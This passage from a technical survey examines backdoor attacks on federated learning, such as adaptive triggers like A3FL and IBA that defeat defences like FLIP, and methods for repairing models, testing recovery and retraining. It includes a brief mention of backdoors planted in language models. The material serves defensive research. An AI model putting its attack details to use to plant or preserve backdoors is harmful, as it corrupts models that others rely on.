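A trigger tuned to the attacker's own model often works less well after the server averages that model with other clients' models. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023; a different team from FLIP's) tries to solve this by anticipating the defence. The attacker simulates a defender who knows the exact trigger and trains the model to ignore it, then adjusts the trigger until it works on both the current global model and the simulated one. The simulated defender is in effect an ideal version of FLIP's honest clients, who have only a reconstruction of the trigger.

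The linear example shows why a trigger that keeps changing is hard to remove. A clean 7 scores 4 points higher for "7" than for "2", and the trigger adds 9 points to "2". Suppose the trigger $\delta$ is now a patch of several pixels that are blank in clean images. When honest clients stamp a pattern $\delta'$ on the patch, training can change the patch's weights only along the direction of $\delta'$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and $\delta'$, and suppose that clients train until $\delta'$ has no effect. The remaining effects are

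$$\text{original trigger: } 9\,(1-c^2) \qquad\qquad \text{best new trigger of the same length: } 9\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

With $c=0.8$, the original trigger still adds 3.2 points, less than the 4 needed, so the attack fails. A newly optimised trigger adds 5.4 points and succeeds. It uses the part of the backdoor that the reconstruction missed, so the attacker does not have to plant anything new. This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values.

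In Zhang, Jia and colleagues' experiments, 100 clients trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With one compromised client and a server that clipped large updates, the A3FL attack succeeded 99.75% of the time, while four rival attacks, including Neurotoxin and F3BA, reached at most 13.9%. With five compromised clients, A3FL's success rate was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack stopped, while the rivals' rates soon fell below 50%. A3FL lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

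Simulating the defender may contribute less to these results than the paper suggests. Zhang, Jia and colleagues varied the weight given to the simulated defender, including a weight of zero, which removes it. With clipping, the highest and lowest attack success rates across these weights differed by only half a percentage point. Optimising the trigger on the current global model was apparently enough in that test. The simulation might matter more against real adversarial training, but their comparison of 13 aggregation rules and defences did not include FLIP.

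Yan and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. As described earlier, A3FL defeated FLIP completely on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and uneven data, while FedBAP stopped the attack. The same happened with a VGG-19 network, on CIFAR-100, and in all three settings with even data. Attack success was 100% every time under FLIP and between 1.8% and 2.8% under FedBAP, though it reached 12.1% in FedBAP's worst single round.

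The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where, with 30% malicious clients, attack success under FLIP averaged 15.4% over the last 20 rounds but reached 94.4% in the worst one. The backdoor was evidently weak in most rounds and returned almost fully in a few. CerP, which optimises the trigger and the malicious model together while keeping the update small, had a success rate of 100% against FLIP on the same dataset and 0.1% against FedBAP.

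These tests do not include FLIP's confidence threshold. Adding it probably would not have made the defence work, because an attacker who keeps optimising the trigger for the target label also raises the model's confidence in that label.

FedBAP had an advantage in these tests because A3FL's default trigger is a square that is always in the upper left corner. An attacker who knew about FedBAP could move the square after the mask search. Yan and colleagues did not test any attack designed against FedBAP, so its results against A3FL do not show that it withstands an adaptive attacker.

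IBA, whose 2023 paper calls the backdoor "irreversible", also uses an adaptive, optimised trigger. It was the strongest of the three attacks in *BackDFL*. Its success rate was at least 50% in 75% of the combinations, while A3FL reached that level in 35%. On CIFAR-10, IBA's success rate exceeded 67% against every defence. Uneven data helped it on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, where Multi-Krum held it to 4.6% on even data but let it reach 84.1% on uneven data.

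Networks without a server differ from ordinary federated learning, so these percentages may not carry over. There appears to be no published test of IBA against FLIP or FedBAP. The closest evidence is their results against A3FL, which suggest that FLIP would do poorly against IBA. How well FedBAP would do is unclear, because it depends on whether the trigger stays inside the mask.

### Triggers that are not one fixed patch

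A group of attackers can split a trigger into pieces and spread them across the image. SADBA (2025) does this with pieces that adapt during training. According to a review by Lian and colleagues, SADBA's objective takes Neural Cleanse into account, but its experiments do not test the attack against that defense. DBA-DFL (2025), the serverless attack mentioned earlier, also splits the trigger. It was tested against FLIP, but the review does not report how FLIP performed.

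Experiments by Lian and colleagues show that the position of the pieces matters. They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, either with four pieces in the corners of the image or with the complete trigger on every poisoned image. The server then repaired the models with Neural Cleanse and 100 clean images. After the repair, the split backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the complete one, although it had been only 7.1 points ahead before. The split backdoor worked more often after the repair in all five runs.

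They did not find the cause. Single pieces of the trigger stopped working when the full trigger did, so the measurements don't support the explanation that the repair removes one piece and misses the others. The researchers ran Neural Cleanse only once, on a finished model, so clients that search for triggers again in every round might do better.

A split trigger could be a particular problem for FedBAP, whose shared mask keeps only pixels that average at least 0.5 across the clients' masks. Suppose the trigger is split into four corner pieces, each piece works on its own, and a different quarter of the clients finds each one. Every trigger pixel then averages about 0.25, so the shared mask is blank. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 would keep all four pieces but might also admit pixels unrelated to the backdoor. This follows from the published rule, but FedBAP's experiments did not include a split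 trigger.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) presents SABLE, an attack that uses a natural-looking object as its trigger. The trigger is a pair of sunglasses for a hair-colour classifier and a small blue cap above the stop sign for a traffic-sign classifier. An image-editing model adds the object to real photographs so that it follows the shape and lighting of the scene. The malicious clients also keep their updates close to the global model and avoid changing the weights that matter most for clean images.

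Herath and colleagues report high attack success and nearly unchanged clean accuracy with 10% to 20% malicious clients under plain averaging, trimmed mean, MultiKrum, FLAME and FilterFL, a recent backdoor filter. The server applies all five methods, so they did not test whether adversarial training by clients would remove the backdoor.

A search for a fixed patch might find a good imitation of the sunglasses. If all the faces are cropped in the same way, a dark strip at eye level would cover roughly the right pixels in every image. An object whose position varies between images would be much harder to imitate.

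Natural triggers also have a weakness that artificial ones lack. Some honest clients will have photographs of people in sunglasses labelled with the correct hair colour, and ordinary training on these directly opposes the backdoor. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a rarer object. But Herath and colleagues point out that the edits don't provide a gradient, so the attacker can't fine-tune the object as A3FL tunes a patch. It would therefore be difficult to use this method to make a trigger that is both natural and continuously adapted to the model.

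### Undoing the honest clients' robustness

Malicious clients can also attack the robustness that adversarial training builds. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* provides evidence of this for small perturbations, but includes no tests with triggers.

Under plain averaging, one malicious client was enough to undo the adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, that training had raised accuracy on perturbed images from 0.6% to 42.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.3% to 80.5%. After a single scaled update from the malicious client, accuracy on perturbed images fell to 0.4% and clean accuracy rose to 85.0%. An operator who monitored only clean accuracy would have seen a 4.5-point improvement.

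This attack requires an unhardened model, which a few malicious clients can make by retraining the hardened one on misleading labels. With only one or two such clients, the resulting model is less accurate on clean images because it overfits to their small datasets.

Trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging, stopped the single update and kept accuracy on perturbed images at 42.3%. But when the server discarded 5% of the values at each end, a gradual attack by five of 40 clients reduced accuracy on perturbed images to 1.1% within 20 rounds. The median failed only when more than half of the clients were malicious.

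The same strategy could probably work against FLIP, though no experiment has tested this. The malicious clients would train the model so that small patterns again push images from one class to another. They could wait until prediction time to choose a trigger, because any of these patterns would serve as one. Honest clients searching for one planted trigger would find many weak patterns instead.

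### Searching for fresh triggers each round

Having honest clients search for the trigger again in every round is not enough to stop an attack that keeps changing it. FLIP does this, and A3FL still defeated it. FedBAP stopped A3FL, although it finds its mask and patterns only once, at the start of the defence.

FLIP's table of class distances may be part of the problem, because an outdated table can lead a client to search for new triggers for the wrong pairs of labels. Updating the whole table each round would fix this but require the heavy computation described in the previous section. FedBAP could similarly repeat its mask search from time to time, which would limit the damage from a trigger that moves. Neither change has published results.

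### Varying the perturbations

The linear calculation suggests that clients should train against many patterns in the same place. A five-by-five colour patch has 75 values. Training on one pattern removes the backdoor along one direction and leaves the attacker 74 others, so clients would need at least 75 sufficiently different patterns to cover them all.

This may be why FedBAP succeeds against A3FL. Each of its 100 clients fills the shared mask with its own pattern, and if these patterns differ enough, together they cover the patch. FLIP's search favours the smallest mask that works, which may leave some of the trigger's pixels untouched. Yan and colleagues found that random colours in the right place were almost as good as optimised ones, but only against a fixed trigger. Repeating that test under A3FL would directly check this explanation.

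Varied perturbations could also help against backdoors that use no patch, as Gao and colleagues' combined method did in centralised training. In a federation, however, malicious clients could work against this kind of robustness too, as unhardening shows.

### Adding a filter at the server

Filtering and clients' adversarial training have different weaknesses. The table gives average attack success rates from Yan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with even data and a ResNet-18. The LP attack poisons only a few critical layers.

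| Defence | Fixed patch | LP | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 3.51% | 97.07% | 4.87% |
| FLAME | 3.47% | 89.59% | 3.91% |
| FLIP | 10.33% | 7.25% | 100% |
| FedBAP | 2.16% | 2.75% | 2.21% |

MultiKrum and FLAME stopped A3FL but not LP, and FLIP did the reverse. A server that ran FLAME while its clients ran FLIP might therefore withstand all three attacks. Yan and colleagues did not test such a combination, and the case for it is weaker on uneven data, where both filters failed against A3FL on CIFAR-10. (They label the even setting 1.0 and the uneven one 0.9. On the usual Dirichlet scale these would be almost the same, so the labels probably refer to a different measure.)

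The unhardening experiments offer some direct evidence for combining adversarial training with stronger filtering. The defence tested there used the median for the five of the network's 21 layers where hardened and ordinary models differ most, and trimmed mean for the rest. With five malicious clients and 10% trimmed at each end, accuracy on perturbed images after 20 rounds was 22.5%, compared with 12.0% for trimmed mean alone. The higher figure is still only about half of the 42.7% measured without an attack.

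Secure aggregation limits the choice of filter. A cap on the size of updates can work with it, but A3FL succeeded almost every time under such a cap. Trimmed mean does not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to sort the clients' values to discard the extremes, and secure aggregation reveals only their sum. The unhardening paper mistakenly treats trimmed mean as compatible with privacy, arguing that the result is a linear function of the updates.

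A filter can also discard the updates from adversarial training. In one of the unhardening experiments, only 15 of the 40 clients generated adversarial examples, but they produced about as many in total as all 40 did when every client took part. Robustness under the median fell by 20% even though no client was malicious. When most clients train only on clean images, the median stays close to their updates, and the hardened updates are outliers. A server that adds such a filter therefore needs most of its honest clients to take part in the adversarial training.

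## Testing whether the model has recovered, and against which alternatives

A low attack success rate after the defence is, by itself, weak evidence that the model has recovered. The trigger may have worked poorly from the start, ordinary training may have removed the backdoor anyway, or the backdoor may return when the defence stops. To separate these cases, a tester can train four models with the same clients, data and random draws: one without attack or defence, one with only the attack, one with only the defence, and one with both. The defence-only model shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody attacks the federation, which Zhang and colleagues did not report for FLIP.

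### When to measure

| Time of measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | The trigger may fool a model that has no backdoor |
| In every round of the attack | The peak may be far above the average |
| After the recovery | The attack-only model may have forgotten the backdoor too |
| After 100 or more rounds without attack or defence | The repair may fade when clients stop stamping images |
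| After a short renewed attack | A remnant of the backdoor may make it easy to restore |

The first measurement, which testers can easily overlook, is how often the trigger works on a model that hasn't been poisoned. In *BackFed*, the optimised trigger of the IBA attack had a success rate of up to 60% on a CIFAR-10 model before any malicious client had poisoned it. A defence could remove the whole backdoor and still leave that 60%.

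An average can also mislead. The benchmark's main measure is the average attack success over the last 30 of 300 attack rounds. The benchmark also reports the peak and the *lifespan*, the number of rounds after the attack in which success stays above 50%. For a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, attack success under the aggregation rule RLR averaged 11.3%, peaked at 100% and had a lifespan of 97 rounds. Success must have jumped again after the attack stopped, which the average doesn't show.

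Lian and colleagues found that 12 of 19 studies of coordinated attacks reported no rounds of training by honest clients alone after the attack. Those studies measured how well the backdoor worked while the attackers kept renewing it, so their results cannot show how long it lasts once the attack stops.

At each test, the tester should count how many triggered images receive the correct label, the target label, another wrong label or no answer, both with and without the confidence threshold. Under continuous attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate against FLIP was 52% without the threshold and 23% with it, so a paper that reports only one of these figures is incomplete. If the trigger has several pieces, the tester should count the results for each piece separately.

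### How test settings change the result

The same defence can appear highly effective or ineffective, depending on the attack schedule. The table gives *BackFed*'s average attack success for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10. In the repeated attack, 10% of clients were malicious and the server drew clients at random.

| Defence | Repeated attack | Single-shot attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
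| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Trimmed mean does better than Krum against the single-shot attack but worse against the repeated attack. In the single-shot attack, the malicious clients scale their updates, making them extreme enough for trimming to remove. But the scaled updates also resemble one another, so Krum, which selects updates with close neighbours, tends to choose a malicious one. In the repeated attack, the malicious updates are not scaled, so they are not extreme enough for trimming to remove.

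FLAME's results differ widely between two similar experiments. Both used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, 100 clients, ten random participants per round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In *BackFed*, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time under FLAME, more often than without a defence, and FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates. Lian and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 27.7%, and FLAME stopped 78% of the malicious updates. Their experiment had four malicious clients, which poisoned 5 images in each batch of 64, while *BackFed* had ten, which poisoned 20. Neither study isolates the setting that caused the difference.

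A high server learning rate lets the backdoor take hold faster, but honest updates also erase it faster once the attack stops. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor grew slowly and lasted longer. A tester who compares two defences at different rates could therefore mistake ordinary forgetting for repair.

Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to last, are less durable when the malicious clients have different datasets. The clients then choose different weights for the backdoor, and honest training overwrites more of them. Researchers who give all the attackers the same images may therefore overstate how long these backdoors survive.

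Errors in attack code can have a similar effect. According to *BackFed*, the official code for A3FL allows pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack significantly weaker. A3FL completely defeated FLIP in Yan and colleagues' tests. If they used the uncorrected code, that comparison needs repeating, although the corrected attack still succeeded 96.9% of the time against plain averaging.

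### Equal attackers, random selection and enough seeds

A fair comparison between attacks gives each the same number of malicious updates. Xie and colleagues compared a distributed attack, in which four attackers each used one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker using the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues added the missing case, in which four attackers all use the whole trigger. In a version of the original experiment with scaled updates, the four attackers with pieces kept 8.5 points more attack success after 100 honest rounds than the single attacker did, and the four with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more. A single attacker who submitted four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger, so most of the reported advantage came from the number of malicious updates.

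Each attack also needs its own tuning. With two local passes, small networks often failed to learn the split trigger, which trailed the whole trigger by up to 56.1 points. When Lian and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each attack, the split trigger did at least as well as the whole trigger. A defence can therefore look stronger than it is when tested against a poorly tuned attack.

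Random selection also varies the number of malicious clients per round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about a third of the rounds have no malicious client. Four or more, the quota in FLIP's main test, appear in roughly one round in 120. A tester should therefore report the number of malicious clients in each round as well as their overall share.

A reasonable plan starts from one base case and changes one setting at a time. The base case could have 10% malicious clients, random selection, a compact patch and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Further runs would try 1% and 40% malicious clients, very uneven and perfectly even data, a trigger split between the corners, a faint trigger over the whole image, and an attack that adapts to the defence. With four models and six seeds each, these eight settings would take at most 192 runs. Testing every combination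 of three shares of malicious clients, three data splits and four triggers would take 864 runs.

The adaptive attacker should target the defence's particular weakness, for example by moving the patch after FedBAP has fixed its mask. The tester should also run the ordinary attack and report the stronger of the two.

Several seeds are necessary because a backdoor often either takes hold or fails. If it works 95% of the time in three runs and 5% in two, the average of 59% is not close to the result of any run. Lian and colleagues used five paired seeds and reported how many agreed on the direction of each difference. They note that all five agreeing gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.0625 in a sign test. Six out of six would give 0.031, so the plan above uses six seeds.

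### Backdoors that return after a repair

A model can still contain a backdoor when the attack success rate is near zero. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored image classifiers with five methods and then tried to restore the backdoors. They trained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as in the original attack, or fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

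The backdoor returned quickly after all five repairs. Attack success rose to an average of about 82% for a method that prunes suspicious neurons and 85% for one based on fine-tuning, although both were among the best repairs by the usual measure. Attack success stayed low when a model that had never had a backdoor was given the same training, so the few triggered images were not enough to create one.

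The earlier linear example shows how this can happen. A clean 7 scores 4 points higher for "7" than for "2", and the trigger adds 9 points to "2". Suppose a repair reduces those 9 points to 3.5. The model now labels the triggered image correctly, so the attack success rate is zero, as it would be in a model without a backdoor. But an attacker needs to add only slightly more than 0.5 points to restore the backdoor, whereas creating one in a clean model takes more than 4. Measuring the probability of the target label on triggered images would reveal the difference, since it is 38% in the repaired model and 2% in the clean one.

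These results are directly relevant to adversarial training because two of the five methods closely resemble what honest clients do. I-BAU is the adversarial unlearning method described earlier, and BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers and trains the model on them, as FLIP does. Neither method removed the backdoor thoroughly.

Min and colleagues also trained backdoored models on correctly labeled images containing the attacker's real trigger. These models resisted the renewed attack, which suggests that this training can work if the trigger it uses is accurate enough. Zhang and colleagues found that training on FLIP's reconstructed triggers lowered attack success almost as much as training on the real one. The two resulting models could still differ much more in how easily an attacker could restore the backdoor.

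An attacker may not even need to change the repaired model. Min and colleagues trained a small network $\phi$ that adds a faint perturbation to each image $x$, so that the repaired model $W_p$ responds as a retuned one $W_{ra}$ would:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[S\big(l(W_{ra};x),\;l(W_p;\,x+\epsilon\,\phi(x))\big)\right]$$

Here $l$ stands for the model's scores, $S$ measures how much two sets of scores differ, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to 16 brightness levels out of 255. At first these perturbations also fooled a clean model, as ordinary adversarial examples do. Min and colleagues therefore added a penalty for fooling a model repaired with the real trigger. Anyone who repeats this test needs a clean model for comparison, or ordinary weaknesses will look like a surviving backdoor.

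They explain the failed repairs by distance. A repaired model can stay so close to the backdoored one that a little training moves it back. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, computes the gradient at a point between the two models and applies it to the repaired model:

$$W_p \leftarrow W_p-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\big((1-\rho)\,W_p+\rho\,W_b\big)$$

where $W_b$ is the backdoored model and $\rho$ sets how far towards it the point lies. The training images carry reconstructed triggers. Min and colleagues report that attack success stayed low after renewed attacks in various settings. Honest clients could do the same if they kept a copy of the backdoored global model, but the experiments used models trained in one place.

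Malicious clients in a federation can renew the attack by taking part again. A test should therefore bring them back for a few rounds after the recovery, with unscaled updates and few poisoned images. It should also apply the same updates to a model that was never attacked. If the backdoor returns in the repaired model much faster than it appears in the other, the defence has suppressed it without removing it.

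### What an operator can check without the trigger

The operator of a real federation does not know the attacker's trigger, so it cannot measure the attack success rate. It can test the defence in a separate copy of the federation by simulating malicious clients, planting a backdoor and running the full test. This measures how well the defence works against the planted backdoor, but the attacker's may be harder to remove.

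To examine the real model, honest clients can search for the smallest trigger that makes it predict each label, before and after the repair. They should use a different search method from the one that produced the training patterns, and test the triggers they find on held-out images. Small patterns can also make a model without a backdoor predict certain labels, so it is better to compare trigger sizes with those for a checkpoint from before the suspected attack than with any fixed limit.

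If a reconstructed trigger fails on all 300 held-back images, the operator can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time on similar images, but the test doesn't show whether other triggers still work.

The operator can also adapt the renewed attack by briefly training a copy of the repaired model on a few images that carry a reconstructed trigger and the suspected target label, then repeating this for every other label. If the model learns one label much faster than the rest, part of a backdoor may remain. The operator should first try this check on planted backdoors, because some labels may be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

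When the server has no images, it depends on the clients' reports, and malicious clients can lie. Suppose a reconstructed trigger works half the time, every client tests the same number of images, and 40% of the clients falsely report no successes. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, which gives a success rate of 30% instead of 50%. The operator should also track clean accuracy and refusals by class, since a sudden loss in one class may indicate sabotage or a harmful defence.

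### Retraining without the malicious clients

Retraining from scratch achieves the strictest kind of recovery, whatever the trigger looked like, but only if the server excludes all the malicious clients.

The malicious clients are hard to identify. Detectors that examine updates performed poorly in *BackFed*. Against a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, FLDetector found 20% of the malicious updates and DeepSight found 10.4%. BackdoorIndicator found 66.6%, but only 10.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Multi-Krum found 83%, but it was given the number of malicious updates. An operator would often need other evidence, such as a security audit of the clients' computers.

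### FedRecover

Retraining asks honest clients to repeat all their work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, let the server estimate most of it. During the original training, the server stores every global model $\bar w_t$ and every client's update $\bar g_t$. After excluding the malicious clients, it starts a new model $\hat w_t$ and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

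$$\hat g_t = \bar g_t + \tilde H_t\,(\hat w_t-\bar w_t)$$

The matrix $\tilde H_t$ approximates how the client's gradient changes when the weights change. The correction is essential because each honest client computed its stored update from a poisoned global model. When Cao and colleagues replayed the stored updates without correcting them, the new model was barely better than random guessing.

Estimation errors build up, so clients still compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five. They also do so when an estimate contains an unusually large value. Without these extra requests, a training run of 2,000 rounds needs

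$$20+5+\left\lfloor\frac{2000-25}{10}\right\rfloor = 222$$

rounds of client work, which saves 89%. Cao and colleagues measured savings of about 88% on MNIST with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and trimmed mean as the aggregation rule. Attack success fell from 100% to 1% and the test error was 7%, the same as after retraining.

FedRecover tolerated some mistakes in identifying attackers. In tests with a sabotage attack, it matched the accuracy of retraining unless the detector missed at least 40% of the malicious clients and the server used plain averaging. In a backdoor test, the undetected clients scaled up their updates further to make up for the excluded ones, but the attack's success rate stayed low when the server used trimmed mean.

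Cao and colleagues also prove that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one if the loss is strongly convex and the server has excluded every malicious client. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental. It comes from two simple image datasets and two tables of numerical features, with no colour photographs. FedRecover does not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to store individual updates.

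### Federated unlearning and certified recovery

*Federated unlearning* removes a client's contribution from a model, often because the client has asked for its data to be deleted. The same methods can remove a malicious client's contribution. FedEraser, an early example, stores updates only at regular intervals, and the remaining clients recompute them one after another.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Crab, a recovery method that stores less history and repeats less training. Crab keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, from each of those, the updates of the 70% of clients that agree best with the combined update. This is 42% of the full history. The server then returns to the latest stored model that the malicious clients had not influenced much. In training runs of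 40 rounds, this model came from rounds 5 to 7 when 10% of the clients were malicious, and from round 2 or 3 when half were.

From there, each remaining client computes a new update $\hat U$, and the server gives it the length of the client's stored update $U$:

$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}$$

The server scales the new update to the length of the stored one, keeping the new update's direction. For example, if the stored update has length 2 and the new one is (0.3, 0.4), the server uses (1.2, 1.6).

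With half of the clients malicious, the recovered MNIST model reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 93.3% after retraining. The CIFAR-10 model reached only 46.6%. Attack success fell to around 10%. Jiang and colleagues consider this almost harmless because their count includes images that really belong to the target class.

Calling Crab's recovery "certified" overstates what the theorem proves. The theorem bounds the distance between the weights of the Crab model and those of a retrained model, but the bound grows with the number of rounds and does not limit attack success. The proof also assumes that both models start from the stored model that Crab returns to. Real retraining starts from a new model, so the theorem does not compare Crab with a model free of the attacker's influence.

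### How robust aggregation works

Robust aggregation is meant to limit the influence of malicious clients in each round without the operator having to identify them beforehand. Suppose four honest clients want to change one weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and a malicious client sends 10. The ordinary average is 2.16. The median is 0.2, and a trimmed mean that discards the largest and smallest values is 0.23.

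If the malicious client sends only 0.4, the trimmed mean is again 0.23, which is 0.03 above the honest average of 0.20. After 100 such rounds the weight would be off by about 3, unless the honest clients' training counteracted the drift. A slow attack can therefore defeat a rule that easily handles a large outlier.

Other rules treat each update as a whole. Krum adds up an update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. Norm clipping limits the length of each update $u$ to a maximum $C$:

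$$u' = u\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|u\|}\right)$$

For each weight, RLR compares the signs of the clients' changes and reverses the server's step if too few clients agree.

These rules take little computation. In *BackFed*, aggregation took between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds per round, compared with 0.35 for plain averaging. But some of the rules greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Accuracy was then 74.8% with plain averaging and 73.3% with norm clipping, but 54.1% with the median and 27.9% with RLR. A low attack success rate under RLR therefore doesn't show that the model is useful.

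None of the tested rules reliably stopped the two attacks with optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 60% of the time under every rule and 100% of the time under all but RLR. Robust aggregation removes a backdoor that is already in the model only by letting honest updates gradually overwrite it.

### Client-side methods without adversarial training

Clients can also try to weaken a backdoor by changing how they train, without making adversarial inputs. In FL-WBC (2021), clients look for the part of the weights where an attack would have the strongest effect and perturb it during local training. In LeadFL (2023), they add a penalty that pushes the second derivatives of the loss (the *Hessian*) towards zero. Neither method requires identifying the malicious clients.

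The blank-pixel trigger would be a hard test for both LeadFL and FL-WBC. In the linear classifier, the second derivatives for a pixel's weights contain the pixel's value as a factor. They are always zero for a blank pixel, so LeadFL's penalty would leave the trigger's weights unchanged. FL-WBC could disturb those weights, but random changes that average zero would not steadily lower them, and averaging over many clients would cancel much of the disturbance. Deep networks may behave differently, because clean pixels and the trigger share weights.

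Fed-CBE, the layer-resetting method described earlier, can erase such weights. Briefly repeating the attack would show whether the resets remove the backdoor or only suppress it.

All three methods act on weights or outputs, so they could in principle protect language models. Trigger inversion adjusts the input in small steps, which it cannot do with words. *BackFed* used model replacement to plant backdoors in a next-word predictor and a sentiment classifier, and both backdoors still worked more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after the attack. Its published experiments did not include FL-WBC, LeadFL or FLIP, although the benchmark is designed to support such client-side defences.

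| Method | Operator must identify attackers first | Main requirement | Main cost | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Honest clients willing to start again | All training rounds | A model without the excluded clients' influence |
| FedRecover | Yes | Every stored update | Server storage and about a tenth of the client work | Nearly the retrained model, in tests on simple data |
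| FedEraser | Yes | Updates stored at intervals | New client work for each stored round | An approximation of the retrained model |
| Crab | Yes | Selected stored updates | Some accuracy | An approximation that starts from an early model |
| Robust aggregation | No | Individual updates, for most rules | Accuracy, under some rules | Little, if the backdoor is already present |
| FL-WBC and LeadFL | No | Changed local training | Extra client computation | A weaker backdoor |
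| Fed-CBE | No | Layer resets and earlier models | Relearning the reset layers | A weaker or erased backdoor |
| FLIP and FedBAP | No | A trigger that the search can locate | Trigger search and extra training | A weaker backdoor |

### A choice for twenty hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals have trained a ResNet-18 to classify scans. Every hospital took part in all 500 rounds, and the server stored every update. A security audit then finds that an attacker controlled the training computers at two hospitals.

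If the other 18 clients retrain the model, each round transfers 36 copies of it, at 44.8 MB each, so 500 rounds need 806 GB of traffic. At ten minutes per round, they take about three and a half days. With its standard settings, FedRecover would need 72 rounds of client work, using 116 GB of traffic and 12 hours, plus time for the server's estimates. It would also need about 470 GB of stored history.

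The hospitals should retrain. FedRecover would save them roughly three days, but its published tests do not cover medical images or a network of this size, and a mistake could harm patients. During retraining, radiologists can read the scans without the model. The saving would matter more for millions of phones, but a server using secure aggregation would not have the individual updates FedRecover needs.

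If the audit finds signs of an attack but does not identify the hospitals involved, adversarial training by the hospitals becomes the better option, together with a limit on the length of updates. Retraining with all 20 would give the attacker another chance to plant the backdoor, and the hospitals would not know whose updates to leave out when running FedRecover. Each hospital probably has enough scans for a trigger search, and with only 20 participants, all of them can join FedBAP's initial search. The hospitals should keep the repaired model out of use until the same defence has removed several planted backdoors from a copy of the federation and kept them from returning after a brief renewed attack.
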